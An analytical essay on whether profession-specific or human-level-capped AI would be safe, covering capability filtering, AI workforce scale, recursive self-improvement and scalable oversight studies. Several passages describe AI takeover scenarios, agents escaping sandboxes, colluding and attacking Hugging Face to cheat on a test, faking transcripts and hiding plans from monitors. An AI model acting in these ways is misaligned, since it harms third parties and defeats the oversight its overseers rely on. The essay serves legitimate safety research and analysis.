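Building AI to the needs of a profession would not keep it at human level. A medical system could be limited to medicine and still be superhuman at it, though people sometimes present profession-specific AI as the modest alternative to superintelligence.

Developers can choose an AI's field, level of ability and professional duties separately. A chess program is superhuman in a narrow field but has no professional duties. A general chatbot instructed to act like a doctor has duties but no limit on its field. A simple program that sorts patients by urgency may have a narrow field and modest ability and still leak their records. When a company calls its medical AI safe because it is "specialised", the word could refer to any of these choices, and a buyer should ask which.

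The needs of a job also set a minimum level of ability but no maximum. Patients need a doctor who is good enough, and few would object to a better one. Anyone who wants a ceiling on ability therefore has to justify it on other grounds, such as whether people can check the work. Aguirre's rule is one way to combine the two ideas, because it allows a superhuman diagnostic tool with a narrow field and little independence.

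### What a consultation takes

How narrow a professional AI can be depends on how much of the job is specialist knowledge. Suppose a 68-year-old man sees his doctor because he has been "coming over funny" since his holiday.

| What happens | What the doctor needs besides medical facts |
|---|---|
| He says he has been "coming over funny" | Everyday language, to find out whether he means dizzy, faint or anxious |
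| His daughter answers most of the questions | A sense of how families behave, and of when to see him alone |
| He takes "the blue ones" twice a day and half a white one | Arithmetic, and some detective work about which drugs he means |
| He drives a school bus | Knowledge of the law, and of what losing the job would mean to him |
| He would rather risk a fall than miss his granddaughter's wedding | The ability to weigh his values without replacing them with her own |
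| His symptoms don't fit anything she knows | Awareness of her own limits, and of whom to ask |
| He comes back three weeks later | Memory of what they agreed |

The doctor can look up the side effects of blood pressure drugs, but not most of the other knowledge she uses, much of which comes from having lived among people. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories, so it would have needed outside records even for the return visit.

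A system that handled the whole consultation well would therefore need a great deal of general intelligence, though it wouldn't have to prove theorems or write an operating system. Other jobs need less. Reading a scan, for example, is closer to translation, because it turns an image into a report. A profession's competence is probably easiest to separate from general intelligence when the work arrives in a standard form and the worker doesn't have to find out what the client wants.

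Drexler's approach would divide the consultation among components: one to interpret speech, another to check for drug interactions, and another to store records of past visits. This could make each part easier to test. But the component that coordinates the others would still need broad understanding to recognise that the school bus matters and call on the right specialist.

Suleyman calls MAI-DxO an "orchestrator", a program that coordinates other AI models, but his essay doesn't say which ones. If they are general models, Microsoft's best evidence for domain-specific AI comes from a specialised arrangement of general systems.

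### Taking medicine out of a model

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead studied separability by trying to train language models that knew as little medicine as possible but were otherwise normal. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for knowledge that developers might want to keep out of a model, such as how to make biological weapons.

Rathi and Radford started with a large collection of educational web pages. A small program labelled each token as medical or not. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In another, they replaced those tokens with a blank marker. For comparison, they trained models on data from which they had removed whole medical documents. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

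To measure the effect, they asked how much computing power an ordinary model would need to do equally badly. Suppose a filtered model trained with computing power *C* makes the same average error on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller amount, *C′*. The slowdown is then

*C* / *C′*.

The largest model with blanked-out tokens had the medical ability of an ordinary model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power, a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30-fold. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

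Average error on medical text slightly overstates how well the filtering works, because the filtering acts on it directly, so Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects didn't noticeably change, although filtering tokens slightly lowered their biology scores. Their answers to common health questions were often irrelevant or false, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

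The models could still learn how to respond to medical questions. After training to refuse health questions, the model with blanked-out tokens refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed learned this poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

This is good evidence that developers can remove a field from a small general model with little damage to the rest, which supports building general systems with deliberate gaps. It is little evidence for building pure specialists, which would mean keeping one field and removing everything else. Removing medicine leaves a model's language, arithmetic and common sense in place, but a model with only medicine would lack most of what the doctor needed when the man said he was coming over funny.

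Gaps in a model's knowledge could be useful for professional AI. A bank doesn't need an assistant trained on virology, and a hospital doesn't need one that can break into computers. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could give the public a filtered model and keep a fully capable one for trusted users. Their results indicate that a developer could add the missing material back without training from scratch. A company might therefore train one base model with several gaps and fill a different gap for each profession, much as pharmacists may handle drugs that other shopkeepers may not.

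The method has limits. The filtered models were poor at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease, so a developer probably couldn't teach them to discuss one and refuse the other. Professions also overlap, so a filter strict enough to remove all of medicine will also remove some biology.

Size is a bigger concern, because a leading model with a trillion weights is more than 500 times as large as the largest in the experiment. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a field from the few examples the filter misses, or from material they find with a search tool. They cite work by O'Brien and colleagues, who found that removing documents from training doesn't stop a model from using the same information when a user supplies it. A filtered model given a medical textbook might therefore be able to use more medical knowledge than its makers intended.

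### Whether special training makes a better specialist

A developer who wants a medical AI can train a model mainly on medicine or adapt one trained on many subjects. LeCun and his colleagues expect specialized models to outperform general ones because resources are limited.

Translation provides a small test of how much specialization helps. Drexler describes a Google system that learned 12 language pairs at once, with no more weights than an earlier system had used for a single pair. Its quality came "reasonably close" to that of the best single-pair systems. Sharing the weights among 12 pairs therefore lowered quality somewhat, but not by much, perhaps because what a system learns about one language helps it with others.

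Rathi and Radford faced the same choice when they built the program that labels medical tokens. They scored each version by F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if the program flags every medical token and nothing else.

| Model behind the labelling program | Score on educational web pages |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model with 395 million weights | 0.812 |
| Model with 65 million weights, trained on educational web pages | 0.834 |
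| Two small models, one reading forwards and the other backwards | 0.880 |
| The same pair, with medical papers as half of their training text | 0.877 |
| A larger pair, also trained on medical papers | 0.894 |

Rathi and Radford conclude that small models built for a task can beat larger general ones. They are right, but most of the improvement came from the new design, and training on medical text added almost nothing. It lowered the score slightly on web pages and raised it from 0.830 to 0.834 on a mixture that was mostly academic papers. Identifying medical words is also very different from treating patients, so this is only weak evidence about AI doctors.

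Specialisation has a clearer advantage in cost. The model with 65 million weights did better than one six times its size. A clinic that sorts thousands of letters a day has good reason to use a small specialised program, even if a large general model would sort them equally well.

Training a model for a specialty can also change how it behaves outside that specialty. Developers often adapt a general model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Rathi and Radford cite a 2025 paper in which Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a language model broadly misaligned.

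This complicates the hope of making AI safer by fitting it to a job. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own records, written by doctors who habitually dismissed some patients' pain. The model could learn to do the same, and it might also become careless about people more generally. The hospital would need to test the model well beyond medicine, even if it planned to use the model only there.

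### What happens to the people in the profession

Suleyman promises that humanist superintelligence will support and grow human roles, not take them away. That promise is hard to keep if developers set out to copy a human job. If a system does everything a radiologist does, a hospital will be tempted to choose whichever is cheaper, so even radiologists who keep their jobs will have less power to bargain over pay. If the system instead does something no radiologist can do, such as predicting a stroke years ahead from a routine scan, the hospital may want more radiologists to act on what it finds.

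On this argument, a professional's level of ability is a bad target for AI because AI at that level can most easily replace the professional. Developers who wanted to help workers would build AI to do things workers can't.

But a system that replaces one person's skill can extend another's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor region has 10 doctors who each see 25 patients a day, and 100 nurses who could each treat 10 more patients a day if they had reliable help with diagnosis. An AI that matched an ordinary doctor at diagnosis would raise the daily number of patients treated from 250 to 1,250. The doctors' skill would be less scarce, but the nurses could do more valuable work. A system that only did what doctors can't would help much less there.

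The effect on doctors depends on how much unmet need there is. If AI took over 80% of the work in each consultation, a doctor could see up to five times as many patients. Fewer doctors would be needed unless consultations also rose fivefold. That could happen where most people never see a doctor, but it is much less likely in a rich city where people already see one when they need to.

A hospital that cuts its medical staff also loses people who can check the AI's work. Senior radiologists learned to recognise a doubtful reading by doing thousands of routine ones. If AI does all the routine readings, the hospital will have to find another way to train their successors.

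## Whether a human-level ceiling would make AI safe

Supporters of a human-level ceiling hope that people could still check, and if necessary stop, systems no cleverer than themselves. But a hospital that gives its routine scans to AI may run short of people who can check the results. The main objection is that limiting how well each copy thinks doesn't limit how fast the copies run or how many there are, and Bostrom counts speed and numbers as two other forms of superintelligence. The copies can also share whatever one of them learns.

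Whether a human-level ceiling would make AI safe therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from AI thinking better than humans do, and on whether AI would stay at that level, since human-level systems can also do AI research.

### Millions of human-level workers

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems no smarter than people could still overpower humanity if they worked together. He does not address whether they would try.

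His argument relies on training a model taking far more computing power than running one copy. He supposes that the first AI able to do anything a person can do at a computer takes 10³⁰ operations to train, and that each copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run about 300 million copies for one year, a number equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more machines.

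These figures describe a system that might exist in 2036. A smaller example, with round numbers for illustration, shows what the argument implies for more modest machines. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Its machines carry out

5 × 10²⁶ / (100 × 86,400) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

If the model needs 10¹² operations per token and each worker generates ten tokens a second, a worker needs 10¹³ operations a second. The same machines could then run about 5.8 million workers at once.

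The real number would be lower, because chips usually do less useful arithmetic when they run a model than when they train one. In training, they process long stretches of text at once, but a model writes one token at a time, and the chips then spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Companies reduce this waste by handling many requests together, but they can't always eliminate it.

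| Efficiency compared with training | Workers running at once | Equivalent in people working 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 5.8 million | 24 million |
| One quarter | 1.4 million | 6.1 million |
| One tenth | 580,000 | 2.4 million |
| One hundredth | 58,000 | 240,000 |

The last column assumes that the AI workers never stop and that an hour of their work is worth an hour of a person's.

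The result also depends on how many operations a model does per token. Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4, 560 trillion, looks far too high. A language model does roughly two operations per weight for each token, so 560 trillion would imply 280 trillion weights, and Aguirre himself says that leading models have up to trillions. His estimate would leave only about 10,000 workers even at full efficiency.

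Even 5.8 million workers are only about 0.1% of the world's working-age population, but the company's AI could easily outnumber the people in a particular profession, because the company could set every copy to work on computer security one day and virology the next. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that each leading American laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, starting within a year or two. A workforce of that size is within the table's range and is large enough to change what a single company can do.

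Karnofsky expects that a large population of AI systems would find a way to keep operating if people tried to switch off their machines, though he agrees that this would make things harder for them. They might use money or threats to recruit human allies, who would rent servers in their own names. They might also pretend to do useful work on a company's machines to hide what they were actually doing. He doesn't think competition between AI companies would help if the AI systems cooperated with one another against people.

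A developer could limit the number of copies of an AI as well as its ability. Karnofsky thinks this has its own danger, which he calls, in Carl Shulman's phrase, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If the world has plenty of computing power and few AI workers, one system that escapes could copy itself onto other people's servers and face little competition for them.

These scenarios are speculative, as Karnofsky says. The copies would have to share an aim, keep it secret and get hold of hardware that nobody could take back. Human-level attackers would also need to take many actions to win, which gives people more chances to catch them. If supervisors checked a random 1% of actions and recognised every bad one they saw, they would have a 1% chance of catching a plot that took one bad action and a 63% chance of catching one that took 100. A superintelligence might need very few actions,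 and people might not recognise any of them as bad. So a ceiling would give real protection against takeover, but less as the number of copies grew and the share of their actions that people could check fell.

### Whether the workers could build something above the ceiling

People built the systems that now solve open mathematical problems, so human-level AI workers could presumably also build something better than themselves, given enough computers and permission to use them.

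The laboratories already use AI for a lot of this work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the companies' own figures. Anthropic reports that the lines of code its average engineer adds each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February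 to about $600 in late August.

These figures show that AI use is growing fast, but they don't measure how much research it produces. More code isn't necessarily better code, and a 100-fold rise can start from a very low level. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in general reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey.

METR has also tested agents on a task with a clear score, the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and that METR estimated each further 1% took about 16 hours of human effort. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already worked on heavily, but the models made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking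 Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that many observers think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging ones.

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI's help is enough for progress to feed on itself. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI would keep improving faster and faster even if a company added no more staff or computers. In their model, it happens when

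*return to research* × *research effort gained from capability* × *capability gained from better methods* > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1, because training methods have become roughly three times as efficient each year while the people and computers devoted to research have also tripled. They put the capability gained from better methods at 6.5, which means doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The remaining number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point of capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

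They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If productivity has quadrupled since then, each point has multiplied it by the sixteenth root of four, or about 1.09. Productivity would have needed to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

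Below the threshold, each round of improvement adds less than the one before, whereas at the threshold the rounds would stay the same size. Suppose a company below the threshold increases its research effort by 1%. Its methods eventually become 1% more efficient, which adds 0.065 points of capability and so raises research effort by another 0.56%. The next round adds 0.32%, and the total increase, including the original 1%, eventually comes to about 2.3%. AI therefore more than doubles the effect of the original increase.

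This is some reassurance that progress won't run away, but much less that a ceiling would hold. AI reached its present level without a self-sustaining loop, and companies keep adding staff and computers, so AI workers at the ceiling could pass it through ordinary progress, somewhat sped up.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on a capability ceiling. Its model has a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for outbreaks, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements compound once the number exceeds 1. This need not happen at any particular level of capability, and it can happen before anyone sees progress speed up. A company might therefore keep every system below a human-level ceiling and still have a research process ready to go well beyond it. Waiting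 periods between models would act on that process more directly.

The 9% figure is also very uncertain. Staff may have overestimated their gains, which would make the true figure lower. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is probably rising. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent return would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the same researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

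Some bottlenecks would slow even a very large AI workforce. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments, as opposed to final training runs, took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. A chip that is running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. If the company in the earlier example used all its machines to run 5.8 million AI researchers, it would have no computing power left for their experiments.

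AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose a training run has two stages of an hour each, and AI makes one of them ten times as fast. The run then takes 66 minutes instead of 120, and speeding up that stage further cannot bring the total below 60. Cunningham and colleagues expect bursts of progress of this kind, mostly on tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics. AI would then pass a human-level ceiling first in those fields, as it arguably has already.

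Computing power may be the firmest limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that new methods have helped large training runs more than small ones. If better methods generally need bigger computers, even a brilliant workforce with a fixed set of machines would eventually stop making progress. However, developers may have found such methods mainly because they expected bigger computers every year and looked for methods that would use them. A workforce limited to the same machines might look for different methods.

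A ceiling that applied only to finished systems would still let AI workers design a stronger one for someone else to train. To be effective, it would also have to cover what AI researchers work on and which training runs a company may start. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if AI systems could fully build their successors, people might be more likely to lose control of them.

### How checking fails as the gap grows

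Even if large numbers of human-level systems could be dangerous, a ceiling would still be worthwhile if systems above it would be much more dangerous. The main reason to expect greater danger is that people would find those systems harder to check.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much harder supervision gets as the supervised model becomes more capable than its supervisor. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" supervises a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. Each model had a general rating, from a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for how well it played each role in each game.

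The ratings work as they do in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11.

A difference in general ability doesn't always produce the same difference in performance at a game. Engels and colleagues assume that a model below some minimum can't play at all, and that above some maximum extra ability is useless, as when two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Between these points, a model's rating in the game rises in a straight line with its general rating. The slope may differ for Guards (the supervisors) and Houdinis (the systems under supervision), so extra general ability may help one side more than the other, depending on the game.

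They used the lines to estimate how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini with a general rating 400 points higher.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other players to find the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
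| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest score, at 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so the debate gave the weaker judge almost no help. In the other three games, a player who chose at random would almost never win, so the low scores there are still better than guessing. On these estimates, a supervisor at a 400-point disadvantage would do badly in all four games.

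The detailed results are less discouraging. In Debate, judges got better as their general ability rose, while more capable debaters were no more persuasive. In Wargames, more capable models were hardly better at escaping. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their flawed programs worked, but they were no better at hiding the flaws. In most of the games, extra ability helped supervisors at least as much as their opponents, so the size of the gap in ability between the two sides seems to matter more than how capable the systems are.

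The games were also simple. Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive, and a model with its own aims might behave differently. People could often spot the hidden flaws easily, and a model that is good at describing an escape might be bad at carrying one out. No people played as Guards, and nobody knows how many rating points separate a person from a given AI system on real work. The study supports the general claim that checking gets harder as the capability gap grows, but it doesn't show where a ceiling should be.

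Work by Engels and colleagues helps explain when raising a ceiling in stages would work. They describe nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose a game favours the supervisor (the Guard), so that it is 400 points better at the game than a supervised model (the Houdini) of the same general ability, and both improve at the same rate. A single step across a general gap of 400 points succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Four steps all succeed only 52% of the time, because there are more chances to fail. When the game favours the Houdini, one step is best.

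The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps. Staging can therefore improve the odds only if supervisors start with an advantage, and it doesn't make a large increase safe by itself.

Each increase also brings a new risk of losing control. Engels and colleagues point out that if a failure is permanent, the chance of keeping control shrinks every time people repeat the process. If each increase had a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after 14 increases. A fixed ceiling would end this series of risks, but the systems below it would still pose everyday risks.

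If people supervised AI workers, a human-level ceiling would keep the gap in ability small but wouldn't reduce the amount of output to check. A person reading 250 words a minute reads about 5.5 tokens a second. Reading everything that 5.8 million AI workers wrote would take more than ten million people reading day and night. In practice, a company would have people check a sample and other AI systems monitor the rest. A ceiling would help here too, because the monitors could be as capable as the workers, but monitors that were copies of the workers would share their blind spots.

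### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's supervision failed in July 2026, when a swarm of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. The agents found a way to leave one another messages on a shared server, used it to reach the internet, and then attacked outside companies to try to cheat on the test.

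For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the message board in one week and 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events. At one minute per event, an analyst would need about seven working weeks to review them.

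Having so many agents clearly made the attack worse. Soon after one agent worked out a way to get data from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others were using it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding such a method by itself. If 1,200 agents can't communicate, on average about one will have the method. If they can, there is a 70% chance that all 1,200 will have it, because only one needs to find it. OpenAI says that by pooling their work, the agents became far more capable than any one of them alone.

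The agents' persistence mattered at least as much. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A person who couldn't solve a problem would probably have stopped or asked for help. These agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier and riskier things as they went on. The investigators named the model that did most of the damage the "highly-persistent internal model".

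Many of the agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject it unless they seemed to have found it honestly. They spent days attacking other companies' systems without improving their scores.

It is harder to judge whether the attack depended on superior ability. The agents found several flaws that nobody had reported and combined them to get into well-defended systems, which very few people could do. Human security researchers also find unknown flaws, and skilled teams combine them, so the work was probably within the range of the best human experts, though the agents did it quickly and on many fronts at once. A ceiling at the level of the median adult would have prevented the attack, but one at the level of the best expert might well have allowed it.

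Greenblatt estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for only about 5% of the activity, although it is about the same size as the main model involved. Persistence may have made more difference than size, but the comparison is weak because fewer copies of GPT-5.6 Sol may have been running.

Karnofsky's argument assumes that AI systems would coordinate against people, and the attack gives this assumption some support. Agents with separate tasks divided up the work, took orders from one another and sometimes put the group's aims before their own. One agent hesitated over an action it recognised as unauthorised, then went ahead because another agent told it to. But some agents refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. Agents also got in one another's way. They cooperated well enough to break into a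 company, but this is weak evidence that millions of copies could carry out a secret plan over several years.

People also had warnings in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI's security staff stopped the tests once they understood what was happening. People could still switch these agents off, but they were slow to see that they needed to.

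OpenAI could probably have prevented most of the harm without using less capable models. It had run the test without many of the protections it gives its customers. When it later put the model into its ordinary ChatGPT setup, the model's tendency to attack computer systems fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are the company's own tests, and it had improved its monitors with the attack in mind, so the monitors might do less well against something new. Even so, changing how OpenAI ran the model made a large difference.

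An expert-level ceiling probably wouldn't have stopped the July attack, but it could make people more likely to notice the next one in time. OpenAI has found that its models cheat in more complex ways as they become more capable. In more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. These examples were only tests and were easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one people get. More capable agents might learn to fake a transcript well enough that nobody noticed, or to keep their plans out of the reasoning that monitors read.

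## Whether training can hit a chosen level

A ceiling on capability can protect people only if developers can build a useful system that stays under it. Developers cannot directly set how capable a system will be relative to humans. They choose the data, the size of the model and what earns a reward, then test the system to find out how capable it is. Whether they can build a system within the human range depends on how wide that range is and whether anything about training slows progress there.

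### How wide the human range is

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line that starts with a mouse and runs far beyond any human, whereas people usually picture one that runs from a fool to Einstein. On his line, the "village idiot" and Einstein sit almost side by side, because their brains have the same parts and differ only in small details. Bostrom draws a similar picture. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum post, disputes this picture and calls it the "Yudkowsky-Bostrom intelligence chart". If the chart also shows how hard each level is to build, AI could pass through the human range before anyone had time to stop it there.

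AI Impacts measured from historical records how long machines took to cross the range of human performance at several tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) found that programs played like beginners almost as soon as they could play at all, then took about 49 years to become superhuman. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) found that crossing the range took more than 30 years in each game. AI Impacts (2020) also timed progress at StarCraft, a strategy video game, and ImageNet, a test of recognising what photographs show.

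| Task | Climb | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38, and at least 33 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to the human record of 2,882. Programs took about 50 years to cover that range, gaining roughly 42 points a year. If progress was even, a developer who tested a new program every year could have stopped within about 40 points of any level in the range.

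These records mostly cover board games, and AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concedes that other tasks may be different. Some of the dates are also uncertain. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers tested some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed the average person.

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) finds both the chart and the records persuasive and tries to reconcile them. One theory comes from AI Impacts. Every generation inherits new harmful mutations, some of which probably make brains work less well. Removing a random part from a car makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the car was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Two brains can therefore be almost identical and still perform very differently. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine*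 concludes that the similarity of human brains is no reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly.

Yudkowsky has since accepted that he was wrong about how long AI would take to cross the range of human ability. The records don't test his separate claim that intelligence far above Einstein's is possible.

For a developer aiming for a chosen level, the number of years matters less than how much a system improves between tests. Chess programmers spent much of those 49 years waiting for faster computers. General models have sometimes improved much faster. In mathematics, they went from roughly an unskilled person's level to answering open research problems in about three years, which is closer to ImageNet's pace than to that of chess.

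A single training run might cross the human range faster still. Suppose a run takes 100 days and a model goes from ordinary to world-class at some task in five of them. A developer who tests the model every two weeks could easily miss the whole climb, but saving a copy every day would give them about five to choose from. A narrow range therefore makes a chosen level harder to hit, but not impossible. The bigger difficulty is that abilities improve at different rates, so a copy that writes like a competent journalist may already be much better at mathematics than most journalists.

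### Whether imitation stops at human level

Hitting human level would be much easier if the model's progress slowed there by itself. That seems plausible for a language model, because pretraining teaches it to predict text that people wrote.

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. For example, anyone with a pencil can multiply the prime numbers 1,009 and 2,003 and write down "2,021,027 = 1,009 × 2,003". A model that has read only as far as the equals sign has to factor 2,021,027 to predict the rest, and with much longer primes nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. A scientist who writes up an experiment copies the results from her instruments, while the model has to predict them. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting a particular person's mistakes requires understanding that person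 very well.

Some commenters thought Yudkowsky overstated this. They said that predicting text perfectly is certainly harder than being a person, but that no model does it, and predicting text fairly well might be easier. A weaker version of his argument still holds, because a model that matches people can still lower its prediction error, so training keeps rewarding improvement past that point. Whether a real model surpasses people depends on its size, design and data.

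Chess offers a way to test this because players have ratings, so researchers can exclude games by stronger players. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) drew on about a billion games from Lichess, a free chess website, to train small language models to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. Three models were trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500, respectively. Their training included no board or list of the rules, and a model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

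The researchers rated each model over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500. The first was closer to 1,450, and under the usual rating formula it would score about 93% against an opponent rated 1,000. The third model did no better than the best players it had learned from.

The improvement depended on how the researchers chose moves from the model's predictions. A language model gives every possible continuation a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favors the most probable ones. At a temperature of 1, the program picks at random according to those probabilities, which is like copying a random player from the training data. It can't beat its best source this way. If one player finds the right move 40% of the time and another 60%, picking between them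 at random gives 50%. At a temperature near zero, the program always picks the most probable move, which is like taking a vote among the players.

A vote can be better than any of the voters. Suppose three judges each get 30% of cases wrong, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

The majority therefore errs in 21.6% of cases. With 11 such judges, the figure is about 8%.

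The same effect shows up in the model's moves. Lowering the temperature raised the share that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%, and much of the benefit came from large gains in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes blunders. Weak players blunder in different ways, so their mistakes cancel. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect the third model failed to improve because stronger players' moves are less varied, and they found less variety in its training games, at least in positions common enough to measure. They also stress that removing mistakes differs from inventing something no expert could have thought of.

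Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose each judge is still wrong 30% of the time, but in 20% of cases all of them share the same misconception. No number of judges will bring the majority's error rate below 20%. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that non-experts often share misconceptions about a topic.

Abreu and colleagues studied this with invented facts, so their model couldn't have already learned the answers. They created simulated experts, each with a mix of true and false beliefs, and used them to generate the training text. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts but the errors were random, a model trained on text from 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This happened because the experts agreed on the true answer more often than on any particular false one.

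They also describe two ways a model can outdo people that don't depend on people's errors being independent. If lawyers write most of the text about law and cryptographers most of the text about codes, a model can learn each subject from the people who know it. A model may also combine facts when no single writer knew all of them. One writer might know that a certain enzyme breaks down a drug, and another that grapefruit blocks that enzyme. A model trained on both writers' text could warn a patient about grapefruit, although neither writer could.

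A developer who wants a system of a certain level therefore can't just train it on people of that level. In the chess experiment, this would have overshot the target by about 450 points. The developer could keep the temperature at 1, since the models beat their sources only at low temperatures, but anyone able to change the setting would get the stronger player. The problem is larger with general text, because a model that imitates millions of people seems likely to have far broader knowledge than any one of them, and to do better than its typical source wherever people's mistakes cancel out.

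### Learning from results

David Silver and Richard Sutton are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that copying people can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman at most of them, because human text doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet, such as new theorems. Human feedback doesn't remove this limit, because an expert who rates a treatment plan before anyone tries it may reject a better plan that she doesn't recognise as better. They suggest that a system trained on experts' reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of gods, and that only interacting with the world could have corrected it.

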